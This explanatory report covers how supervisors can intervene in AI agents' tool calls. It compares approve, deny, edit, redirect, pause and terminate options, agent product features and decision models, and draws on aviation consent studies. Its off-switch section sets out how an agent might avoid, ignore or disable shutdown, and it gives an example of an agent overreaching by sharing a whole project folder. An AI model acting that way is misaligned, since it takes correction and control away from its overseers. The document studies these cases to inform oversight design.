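# Intervention options for people who supervise AI agents

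## What a supervisor can tell an agent to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. A supervisor is a person who watches an agent and can change what it does. When an agent is about to take a consequential action, the software around it often pauses so that the supervisor can approve or deny the action, which is called binary approval. Other systems let the supervisor correct the agent before it continues, give permission within limits, pass the decision to a colleague, do the step personally or end the work. The intervention vocabulary is the set of distinct instructions that a supervisor can give before or during the work.

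Giving a supervisor more commands adds risks, even though nobody has to use the extra ones. A supervisor with eight commands can choose the wrong one, the agent has to act correctly on whichever one it receives, and an attacker has more kinds of permission to forge. Whether the extra commands are worth these risks depends on what each one makes the agent do next.

### Where a person can step in

An agent works in a cycle. It reads its instructions and any other material it has, plans, and proposes a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs. The agent waits while the surrounding software executes the call, then observes the result and starts the cycle again.

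*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, holds its passwords and passes on its tool calls. E is the environment where those calls take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The model only proposes actions. The harness contains the approval gates, and the user or institution may stay available to clarify, approve or take over.

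After an intervention, state can remain in three places. The model has a record of the conversation so far, the harness may hold a pending call or a stored permission, and the environment keeps the effects of what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. An instruction can change one of these and leave the other two as they were.

A person can step in at five points in the cycle:

- **Before the run**, by setting the task, the tools and the limits.
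- **At the plan**, by reviewing the intended course of action as a whole. This is plan-level oversight.
- **At one action**, while the harness holds a single tool call. This is step-level oversight.
- **During execution**, by interrupting work that is already under way.
- **Afterwards**, by checking the result, repairing it and changing the instructions for next time.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five oversight mechanisms that recur in the literature for computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop much as a person would. Plan preview shows the intended workflow before anything consequential happens. Step confirmation adds a checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Interrupt, pause or takeover lets a person correct the agent while the screen is still changing. Action explanation records why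 the agent considers a step appropriate. A preference for reversible actions makes the agent write a draft instead of sending a message, do a dry run instead of executing, or move files to the recycle bin instead of deleting them.

Only the second of these is an approval prompt. Explanation and reversibility make the other options easier to use well, but they are not instructions themselves. A supervisor can judge a step better when the agent explains it, and can safely take longer to review a draft. Chen and colleagues would match the mechanism to the stakes, using logging and a later check for low-risk navigation, and preview, confirmation or explicit approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They present a survey and a framework, so they do not measure how much any of the five helps.

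### Ten instructions and one email

Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to email a client a summary of a project. The agent writes a good summary, then proposes a call to the email tool with the client's entire mailing list in the recipient field. The harness holds the call, so no email has been sent.

| Instruction | What the agent must do next | What state remains | Effect on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
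| Approve | Execute the call as proposed | A completed action, with its result in the agent's record | The whole list receives the summary |
| Deny | Drop this call and choose another step | An unchanged environment, an open task and an unexplained refusal | Nobody receives it, and the agent has to guess why |
| Deny with a reason | Drop the call and choose a step that meets the objection | The same, plus the objection in the record | "Too many recipients" points the agent to the right field |
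| Edit | Accept the supervisor's values in place of its own | A completed action that differs from the proposal | The supervisor swaps the list for one address, and the email goes |
| Redirect | Revise its goal, plan or next action and continue | An open task with a new instruction | "Send it only to our contact" produces a new proposal |
| Approve on conditions | Act within the stated limits and come back for anything outside them | A permission that may outlast this call | A call with one named recipient passes; the mailing list does not |
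| Defer | Hold the step until another person, or a later time, settles it | A waiting call that somebody has to own | The account manager, who knows the list, decides |
| Take over | Leave the step to the supervisor, then continue from the new state | An environment that somebody else has changed | The supervisor sends the email and hands back the rest |
| Pause | Start nothing new and keep its place | A run that can resume, with the call still waiting | The supervisor has time to look up who is on the list |
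| Terminate | End the run | No run to resume; earlier effects stay | The summary goes nowhere, and any remaining work stops too |

A bare denial is the only corrective that binary approval offers, and it rules out just one call. The supervisor objected to the email's recipients, but the same "no" could have meant that they disliked the wording, wanted the email to go tomorrow, thought the summary was confidential, or didn't want anybody emailed. An agent that settles on the wrong explanation may polish the text and propose the same mailing list again. It may split the list in two, or put the summary in a shared folder that the same people can open. Even a well-behaved agent may do these things, because it has an unfinished task and very little information about what went wrong. Each further guess that reaches the supervisor is another prompt to answer, which adds to approval fatigue, the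 decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar prompts.

When a supervisor gives a reason for an objection, the agent has less to guess, but it may still have to guess. For example, "too many recipients" leaves unclear whether the summary should go to one person or to a project team of six. The supervisor can clarify this through redirection, which means changing the agent's goal, plan or next action while it continues. This requires the supervisor to write an extra sentence and the agent to read it correctly.

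Editing the call is faster when the mistake is in one field, but it may not fix the cause of the mistake. If the agent took "the client" to mean everyone the client has ever written to, it will make the same mistake with the invoice an hour later. Unless the harness adds the change of recipient to the model's context, the agent may also act as though the whole list had read the summary and refer to it in the next message.

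Conditional approval is permission that holds only within stated limits, such as a recipient, an amount, a folder or a period. If the harness checks the recipient field against an allowed address, it blocks email to any other address, such as a mailing list, however the model interprets the instruction. But a condition stated only in the conversation works only if the agent follows it. A supervisor can also make such a permission or ban a standing rule by setting it in advance for every later action it covers.

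Like the supervisor, the agent can defer a decision. It could have asked who should receive the summary before proposing anything. Deferring does little harm only if someone then makes the decision. If a call waits for an account manager who is on holiday, the effect on the client is much the same as if the call had been denied.

Pausing and terminating look alike in the first second. Afterwards a paused run still has its plan, its record and its pending call, and a terminated one has to start again. Neither recalls mail. Had the tool been sending the summary one address at a time, and had the supervisor hit either button after forty, forty people would have it. (Products and standards also disagree about what "stop" covers.)

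### Sheridan's ten levels and the five user roles

Engineers were sorting the division of work between people and machines long before language models. The best-known scheme has ten levels, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading companies' in-house agents by risk, traces it to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), give the list in full, after Sheridan. In slightly simpler words, the machine:

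1. offers no help, so the supervisor does everything;
2. sets out all the alternatives;
3. narrows them to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves;
6. gives the supervisor a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, and always reports afterwards;
8. acts, and reports if the supervisor asks;
9. acts, and reports if it decides to;
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the supervisor.

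Binary approval (level 5) and a timed veto (level 6) can look nearly identical on a screen, since both show the proposed email and a button that blocks it, but they differ in what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is at lunch, the agent sends nothing at level 5, but at level 6 it emails the entire mailing list when the time runs out. Human-factors researchers call level 5 management by consent, where the machine acts only after the person agrees, and level 6 management by exception, where it acts unless the person objects.

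Dekker and Woods criticize the list for leaving open how the supervisor should decide when to intervene, when to back off and how to move between levels. The list has another gap for anyone designing an agent's controls, because the levels cover who chooses and who acts but not what the machine does after a "no". Denial, denial with a reason and redirection therefore all fall on level 5, although they send the agent in different directions. Conditional approval fits no single level, because the agent acts freely inside the limit and asks outside it.

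A newer scheme sorts by the person's role in the whole task. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate this, they describe the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling one request under five different user roles. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

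A user acting as *operator* directs the work and gets the agent's help on demand. The *collaborator* plans and carries out steps alongside the agent, and can edit the plan, change the agent's output or take control at any time. The *consultant* lets the agent lead and provides preferences and expertise when asked. The consultant can pause the agent, request changes by message and have it rerun steps, but may be unable to take control or edit the output directly. The *approver* chooses in advance which actions need approval, and otherwise hears from the agent only when it meets a problem it cannot solve, such as a missing password. The *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

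The supervisor has fewer controls as the agent's autonomy increases. Editing and takeover may disappear between collaborator and consultant, and free redirection disappears between consultant and approver. The last step removes approval, leaving only termination. Binary approval therefore belongs to the second most autonomous of the five levels, while on Sheridan's list it sits in the middle. The two schemes measure different things, since Sheridan's levels describe one decision. As Feng and colleagues also accept, an agent that has to ask before every action is tightly controlled, even if the supervisor can only answer "yes" or "no".

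Their approver example also includes an easy remedy for the guessing problem. The agent proposes a format for the report, and if the user rejects it, the agent offers alternatives to choose from. In the mailing-list case, the agent would respond to a denial with a short menu: email one contact, email the project team, or send no email. A menu helps only if it includes the right answer, but it takes the supervisor only one click.

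Feng and colleagues proposed the five roles as a conceptual framework and did not test them on users. They also left open several questions about the extra options, including how an agent should respond when a user asks to take over and how to keep approvers from approving actions without reviewing them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* nevertheless adopts the roles as its measure of autonomy.

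### What products offer at the end of 2026

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built two interventions into Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for running agents. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with a human-resources assistant that books time off. Under *user confirmation*, the employee sees the proposed request and clicks Confirm or Reject. Under *return of control*, the agent passes the details of the request to the application instead of executing it. The employee gets a form with the number of days and the start date filled in, notices that the leave begins on a Sunday, changes the date and submits the form, and the application books the leave.

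Return of control thus covers editing and a form of takeover, and it transfers responsibility to the person along with the action. In AWS's example, the agent checks a request for three days against a balance of five and passes it on, and the employee then changes the three to a hundred. The agent's check no longer applies, and only the booking system's own validation can stop the request. Someone who edits the mailing-list email could likewise put in a second wrong address that the agent has never checked.

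User confirmation is a purely binary form of approval. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the service runs the function on CONFIRM and does not run it on DENY, and the application returns the answer in a field of the next request. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* says that the service ignores the ordinary text field of a request that carries such results. If a supervisor typed "no, only to our contact" in that field when denying an action, the explanation would not reach the agent. The developer would have to pass it some other way.

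Neither feature has been available to new customers since July 30, 2026, when AWS closed the service to them and renamed it Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Accounts that used the service in the preceding twelve months can keep using it, with no end date, but AWS plans no new features for it. AWS's list of equivalents in the successor, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, maps return of control to "inline functions" and has no row for user confirmation.

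An inline function is a tool that runs in the customer's own code. AWS's *Tools* says that when the agent calls the function, the harness pauses and passes the call to that code, the code determines the response, and the run resumes once the matching result comes back. A missing, duplicate or stale result cannot resume the run. Developers can use inline functions to implement any of the ten instructions, including a plain yes or no, but they have to write the code themselves and choose where to apply it. AWS's sample defines a separate tool for requesting purchase approval, which protects the buyer only when the agent calls it. Making the email tool itself an inline function is stricter, because every email must then pass through the customer's code.

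OpenAI took a different approach with Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025. According to *Introducing Operator*, users typed passwords and payment details in a takeover mode, during which the agent collected nothing and took no screenshots. The agent also asked for confirmation before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, and refused some tasks, including bank transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, a watch mode required the user to supervise actively. The *Operator System Card* presents the confirmations as one of several safeguards, alongside refusals and monitoring for threats.

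Unlike Bedrock, Operator asks for confirmation because OpenAI trained the model to do so. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it reported a confirmation rate of 94% on its own test, up from 92%, and 100% for the financial transactions in the set. Those rates are good for trained behavior, but a gate in the harness fires every time the agent calls the tool it guards. The advantage of training is that it covers actions no developer thought to list. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in the summer of 2025, so Operator's documents are best read as a record of the design.

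Developers who build their own agents usually start from a framework, and the range of interventions has grown most in these frameworks. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, defines five typed decisions. *Proceed* lets a tool call through. *Deny* blocks it and gives the model a reason. *Guide* cancels it and returns feedback for another try, *transform* changes the contents and lets the call continue, and *confirm* pauses for a human. In the documentation's email examples, one handler guides the agent when a message lacks a subject line, and another removes social security numbers from the text before it is sent. After a tool call has run, only *proceed* and *transform* are available, because the call can no longer be blocked.

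When a handler redirects a model by using *guide* to send back its response, the model tries again, and Strands Agents sets no limit on retries. According to the documentation, developers are responsible for making sure the exchange ends, for instance by counting attempts and switching to *deny* after repeated failures.

But code makes four of the five decisions. The person is involved only in *confirm*, and has far fewer possible answers. The ready-made approval handler in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* takes "y", "yes" or the value true as approval and cancels the call otherwise, so by default a supervisor who types "yes, but only to our contact" denies the email. Developers can enable one more answer, "trust", which approves the call and skips the prompt for that tool for the rest of the session. Because this rule is tied to the tool's name, a supervisor who trusts the email tool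 after one harmless message also approves any later email to the mailing list in that session. For anything beyond approve or deny, the documentation points developers to the lower-level pause-and-resume mechanism.

Other frameworks offer similar options. Agno's *User Confirmation* describes a pause before any tool that the developer has marked, followed by approval or rejection. AgentScope's *Human-in-the-Loop* explains more clearly than most that a pause leaves the agent's reply "parked, not finished", with the remaining tool calls waiting. LangChain's middleware adds editing, so a person can approve, edit or reject each call. None of this documentation reports whether supervisors with more options let fewer bad actions through.

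Guidance for companies that deploy agents also goes beyond approve-or-reject, and some of it goes further than the products do. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework replaces the choice between allowing and killing an agent with graduated responses, from slowing its tool calls, to cutting it off from sensitive resources, to a kill switch in critical cases. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, distinguishes stopping, escalating to a human and retrying with a revised plan. Singapore's media and technology regulator wants human checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by users. A common theme in 2026 is that people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, using controls the agent cannot tamper with, and that developers can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

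Reversal is the only item there that none of the ten instructions provides. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can roll them back together. This works well for files and database entries but is little help with an email that has already reached a mailing list.

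## Theory of when an extra option helps

Adding a redirect button to an agent interface that offers just approve and deny helps only if the agent has proposed something wrong, the supervisor notices, and correcting the proposal achieves more than refusing it. The button can do harm at every prompt, including those where the agent was right. A small decision model shows how the possible benefit and harm compare.

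### The value of a redirect button

Let p be the probability that a proposal is wrong and d the probability that the supervisor notices a wrong one. Under binary approval, the supervisor denies every wrong proposal they notice. With the extra button they can correct it instead. The correction takes effort c and recovers value v, which is whatever it achieves beyond a bare denial: the task gets done, and the agent doesn't return with more bad guesses. If v is larger than c, the average gain per proposal is

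gain = p × d × (v − c)

Because p and d multiply, a supervisor who notices nothing gets nothing from the button, however valuable a correction would be. The costs, by contrast, don't depend on noticing anything. Let k be the extra time spent choosing at each prompt, s the probability that the larger menu makes the supervisor pick the wrong instruction, and L the loss from such a slip. Then

net gain = p × d × (v − c) − k − s × L

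In an illustrative case, 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, so p = 0.05. All gains and losses are in minutes of the supervisor's time. A correction saves 10 minutes and takes 2 to write, for a net gain of 8.

| | d = 0.136 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals noticed | 6.8 | 30 |
| Gain before costs | 54 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Extra time per prompt that would cancel the gain | 3.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
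| One-hour slips that would cancel the gain | 0.9 | 4 |

Researchers measured the lower value of d in an experiment with people overseeing a software agent, and the higher value is a more optimistic assumption. At the lower value, one extra slip in 1,000 prompts is enough to make the button a net loss if each slip wastes an hour. A slip could plausibly waste that much time, for example if a supervisor clicks "approve" instead of "redirect" and the agent emails an entire mailing list.

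Only slips that the new option causes count here, since people also make slips with just two buttons. How much harm a slip does depends on which instructions the supervisor confuses. A supervisor who mistakes "deny" for "redirect" may need one more prompt, so a designer can reduce L by placing those two buttons together and "approve" elsewhere.

The model leaves out false alarms, which could outnumber justified interventions. The supervisor also sees 950 good proposals, and wrongly objecting to 1% of them would lead to 9.5 needless interventions, compared with 6.8 justified ones at the lower detection rate. A false alarm could do less harm with redirection than with denial, because the agent keeps working, or more harm, because the supervisor has replaced a right action with a wrong one.

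### How long a choice takes

The Hick–Hyman law gives a rough floor for k. The psychologist William Hick found that response time grows with the logarithm of n + 1, where n is the number of choices:

T = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here b is the time a person needs per bit of decision, which researchers have to measure. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a theoretical paper on human-computer interaction, explains that the added 1 covers the case in which no signal comes. At an illustrative 0.15 seconds per bit, going from two options to three adds 0.06 seconds per prompt, and going from two to ten adds 0.28 seconds. Over 1,000 prompts, that adds up to about one and five minutes respectively, which is small even compared with a gain of 54.

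Ray Hyman extended the law to options with unequal probabilities. A rarely used option, as redirection will usually be, adds little to the average choice time, but people take longer to choose it when they need it.

But the law describes only an expert picking among given options, as *Predicting Human Performance in Vertical Menu Selection Using Deep Learning* (2018) points out, and real menus add time for visual search and for learning where things are. The law also leaves out the time spent reading the proposal, working out which instruction fits, and typing "send it only to our contact". A supervisor who pauses for four seconds at each prompt to remember what "approve on conditions" does loses more time than the button saves at d = 0.136.

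### Better detection or another button

Whether to add a redirect button or help the supervisor notice more wrong proposals depends on H, the harm from letting a wrong proposal through compared with denying it. Under binary approval, raising the detection rate from d to d′ gains p × (d′ − d) × H. Adding the redirect button gains p × d × (v − c).

If cleaning up after an undetected mistake takes an hour, the button at d = 0.136 is worth as much as raising detection by 1.8 percentage points. Raising detection to 0.6 would catch another 23.2 mistakes and save 1,392 minutes, about 26 times what the button saves. Higher detection would also make the button more than four times as valuable. A developer in this position should first improve detection, through clearer previews or fewer pointless prompts, and add the button later.

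The order reverses when mistakes are easy to notice and missing one wastes little time. Suppose the agent writes drafts to a folder, each missed bad draft wastes 5 minutes, and the supervisor notices 60% of bad drafts. Perfect detection would save another 100 minutes per 1,000 proposals, and the redirect button would save 240.

All of this assumes that d stays the same whatever buttons are on the screen, which may well be wrong. A longer menu could draw attention away from the proposal, or having to write a correction could make people read more closely. Only experiments can show whether either effect occurs.

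### What each instruction tells the agent

The value of a correction also depends on how much the agent learns from it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each human intervention as a choice from a set of options, including the ones the person passed over. Their formula gives the probability that a person with aims r chooses option x:

P(x | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(x))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), summing over every option c in C

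C is the set of options the person had. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the course of action that would follow from it, and r scores that course by how well it serves the person's aims. If an option could lead to several courses, the formula uses their average score. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and at β = 0 they choose at random.

The agent sees x and uses Bayes' rule to infer r. It multiplies its prior belief in each possible r by the probability of x given that r, then rescales the results to sum to one. When β is very large, this reduces to keeping only those r under which the chosen option's course scores at least as high as that of every option the person passed over.

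In the mailing-list example, suppose the supervisor makes no mistakes and the agent starts with six equally likely ideas of what the supervisor wants: send the summary to the whole list now, to the whole list tomorrow, to the whole list with different wording, to the project team, to one contact, or to nobody.

| Instruction | What the agent can infer | What it rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
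| Deny | Sending nothing now is better than sending this email | The whole list, now, as worded | The other five ideas |
| Edit the recipient to one contact | This recipient is better than any other the supervisor could have entered | All the ideas except one contact | Whether the same applies to the next email |
| Stop | Halting here is better than finishing the plan | The plan taken as a whole | Which step was wrong |

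After a denial, the agent's next guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, while the edit leaves it nothing to guess about this email. The denial gives the agent about 0.26 bits of information and the edit about 2.6. A stop can be even less specific than a denial, because the supervisor may have had no objection to the email and stopped the run over an invoice the agent planned to write next.

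The edit is this informative only if the agent considers all the other recipients the supervisor could have typed. Jeon and colleagues also describe a narrower reading, in which the agent compares the supervisor's version only with its own. The agent would then learn that one contact is better than the whole list, but not whether the project team would be better still.

Adding an option also changes what the agent can infer from the existing ones. If the supervisor denies an email that they could have edited, the agent can infer that no edit would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this information "meta-choice" and tested it in a simulation, where an agent crossed a grid towards a goal while avoiding lava, and a simulated person could correct its path or switch it off. An agent that considered why the person had picked one type of feedback over the other ruled out more wrong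 aims than an agent that considered each instruction on its own. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, an agent that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly wrong beliefs.

Real supervisors may choose more randomly than designers would like. Denying takes one click, while redirecting requires writing a sentence, so a supervisor in a hurry may deny an email that only needed a different address. If the agent treats the denial as a considered decision, it drops the email. It may also apply the wrong lesson to later actions, so the loss L from a slip can extend beyond the original action.

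### Why an agent would wait for an answer

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid the supervisor's answer, since being stopped would keep it from reaching the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would prefer to leave its off switch working. In their game, the agent has one possible action, worth an unknown amount U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. A rational person lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is therefore

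Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives numbers for a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

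The argument depends on Alice being right about what is good for her. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person make mistakes, the incentive to wait grew with the agent's uncertainty and shrank as the person became less reliable. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that is certain of the person's preferences should wait only if the person never errs.

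Communication errors weaken the incentive in the same way, and a crowded menu could cause them. In Neth's second version of the hotel case, the value ranges from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the assistant receives the opposite of Alice's answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Once e exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by not asking.

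The main objection is that the agent's uncertainty may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, an agent might disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere and then decide for itself. Once it has learned everything available, it gains nothing from waiting. Defenders reply that an agent that has truly learned a person's aims will act on them anyway, so the person no longer needs the switch.

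That reply works only if the agent could have learned the right aims in the first place. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an agent that learns what a person values while helping them, and that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The faulty agent ignores the instruction to shut down because it treats the wrong part as certain. In the 5% of cases where the error matters, the person loses 50, which makes their expected payoff for the whole game negative. When Carey hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can earn 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the agent having a correct picture of human values.

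For software agents, the harness can be that module, because its blocks work regardless of what the agent expects the supervisor to say. But the harness can't carry out a redirection, because the agent itself has to understand and act on it. Redirection therefore can't replace a denial that works without the agent's cooperation.

Supervisors also often know less than the agent about the action in front of them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person may then do best by not always waiting. In one of their examples, an agent has code for deleting files that suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

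| Computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits and the person can only allow or stop the code, their best possible average is 1. If the agent runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75.

Conditional approval does better than either. The person can answer "run it only if it suits version 2.0", or the same for 1.0, so the pair collects +3 and +5 and avoids both losses, for an average of 2. The agent still waits every time. The extra option helps because the person knows the condition and the agent can check it, and neither could decide well alone.

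Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but they also construct cases in which a limited channel between person and agent makes the agent wait less often.

### Equal risk, different best action

The decision model used a single v for all corrections, but whether a correction helps depends on the run. An agent about to email the whole mailing list and an agent that has just done so are both very likely to fail at their task, but redirection helps only the first.

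*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decision to intervene should depend on the difference between the expected result of intervening and that of letting the agent continue. Many oversight systems instead call for help when the agent's estimated risk of failure passes a threshold. The paper gives an example of two states with the same failure risk, 0.82. Handing the task to an expert saves it in the first state, but nobody can save it in the second, where quitting is the best option.

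To measure how much this matters, they replayed agents' runs up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Most of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, where the expert was a built-in planning program. They scored each decision rule by its regret, the average shortfall from the best of the three actions. With the same algorithm and inputs, training to predict failure gave a regret of 0.51, while training to predict the value of the intervention gave 0.09.

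In one test, recalibrating the agent's confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change regret, because the recalibrated scores still ranked the states in the same order. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not distinguish these two groups.

The advantage held up on 300 new tasks in which a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, could take over from the agent. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task succeeded on 40%. Still, with the penalty for a failure equal to the reward for a success, the controller trained on outcomes scored 0.020, barely above the −0.010 for quitting every task at the first decision.

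Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer. Regret fell from 0.42 to 0.39 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.44 to 0.42 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. The HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the self-check with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.03 to 0.13, which suggests that the original intervention was too weak for its timing to matter much. The gain on HotpotQA hardly changed.

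The helper in these tests was always a program, so the results don't account for a person's slips or inattention. They do give a reason to alert supervisors at points where they can still change the outcome. Learning to defer uses a similar idea, in that a model's training takes account of how well the expert would do. How long the helper stays also matters. When the helper in ALFWorld took only two or three steps, predicting the value of intervening was no longer better than predicting failure. Only a controller that predicted the results of both intervening and continuing still had an advantage.

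## Simulator studies of pilots and air traffic controllers

Every corrective option depends on a supervisor noticing that something is wrong, and aviation researchers measured how often people notice long before language models could run tools. By the 1990s an airliner's computers could fly most of a descent, and regulators planned to let air traffic controllers send instructions to the cockpit as digital messages, a system called data link. The pilot would accept or refuse each message, and the computers would carry out the accepted instructions. This arrangement is called management by consent, and it works much like approving an agent's tool calls.

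### What pilots missed when they gave consent

The closest older test of binary approval is *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents. The pilots received a series of clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. A pilot who recognized the conflict could refuse the clearance or step in. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and the automation went ahead with their consent.

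*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong, for instance because it tells the crew to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unwanted way. The pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

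Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions by the automation are so hard to notice. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the few indications that would confirm what they expect, rather than scan every instrument. They may notice when the automation omits an action, because the expected change doesn't appear. When it takes an extra action, the expected change still appears, and the unexpected one shows up where the pilot has no reason to look.

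Some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the new runway means landing from the opposite direction, but if it is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Checking that the computer has the right runway won't show the pilot that the limits are gone.

Software agents can mislead a supervisor in the same way when they overreach, which means doing more than the user's task called for. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to send a project summary to one client contact, and the agent also gives that contact access to the whole project folder. The recipient and the text of the email are correct, so a supervisor who checks only those will approve.

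In the summary of his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) lists high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation among the causes of missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in the automation is surprising, because one would expect a suspicious pilot to check more carefully.

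Olson and Sarter also compared text with graphic displays and tested loading clearances into the flight computers automatically. The dissertation summary does not list display format as a cause. In the 1999 simulator work that Olson describes, pilots with automatic loading were less likely to notice the impossible "descent" and knew less about their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix the wrong problem, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

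*An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) describes an MIT simulator experiment in which nine airline pilots received a mix of acceptable and unacceptable clearances. The pilots caught 96% of the 83 clearances that would have taken them into bad weather, but only 55% of the 52 that contained a wrong destination or a wrong point for starting the approach. They could see storms and their route on the same screen, whereas a routing error looked like an ordinary change of plan.

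Drawing the clearance on that screen helped further. Pilots spotted every weather error immediately, compared with 52% when they read the clearance as text and 56% when they heard it. They caught nearly all of the weather errors they had first missed later in the procedure. Across all types of error, pilots detected 91% with graphics, 78% with text and 76% with voice, although nine pilots were too few to establish that difference statistically.

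Hahn and Hansman's results on automatic loading were the opposite of Olson's. Pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer loaded the clearance and 42% when they typed it in. Typing may have taken attention they needed to judge the route. But this comparison also had too few cases, and the simulator's keypad differed from the one in the pilots' own aircraft, which may have made typing unusually demanding. It remains unclear whether making a supervisor enter an action by hand helps.

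The 55% detection rate for routing errors is close to the more optimistic rate of 0.6 in the decision model above, but it probably overstates how often people catch errors in ordinary supervision. Each simulator run was meant to contain two bad clearances, so the pilots soon had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one bad proposal in twenty.

Nobody appears to have repeated Olson and Sarter's experiment since 2020, but data link is now in routine use and crews are making related errors. OPSGROUP, an information-sharing group for flight operations staff, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded 20 deviations at Teterboro Airport in 2022. In these cases, a message changed part of the route, and the crew didn't reload the departure procedure that went with it. The automation had not made all the changes the new route required. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt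 FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023) adds that some pilots read this kind of message as permission to fly straight to the named point.

Over the North Atlantic, crews can make a different mistake by answering a request to confirm their route before they load the new one. OPSGROUP explains that controllers then receive the old route. The FAA advises crews to load the route, verify that it matches the clearance, and only then confirm it. These reports show that the errors occur outside simulators, but they don't give an error rate because they don't count the messages that crews handled correctly.

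### Why pilots still preferred consent

Before the simulator study, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about how they wanted to work with automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They moved toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. The automation had surprised 78.2% of them, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

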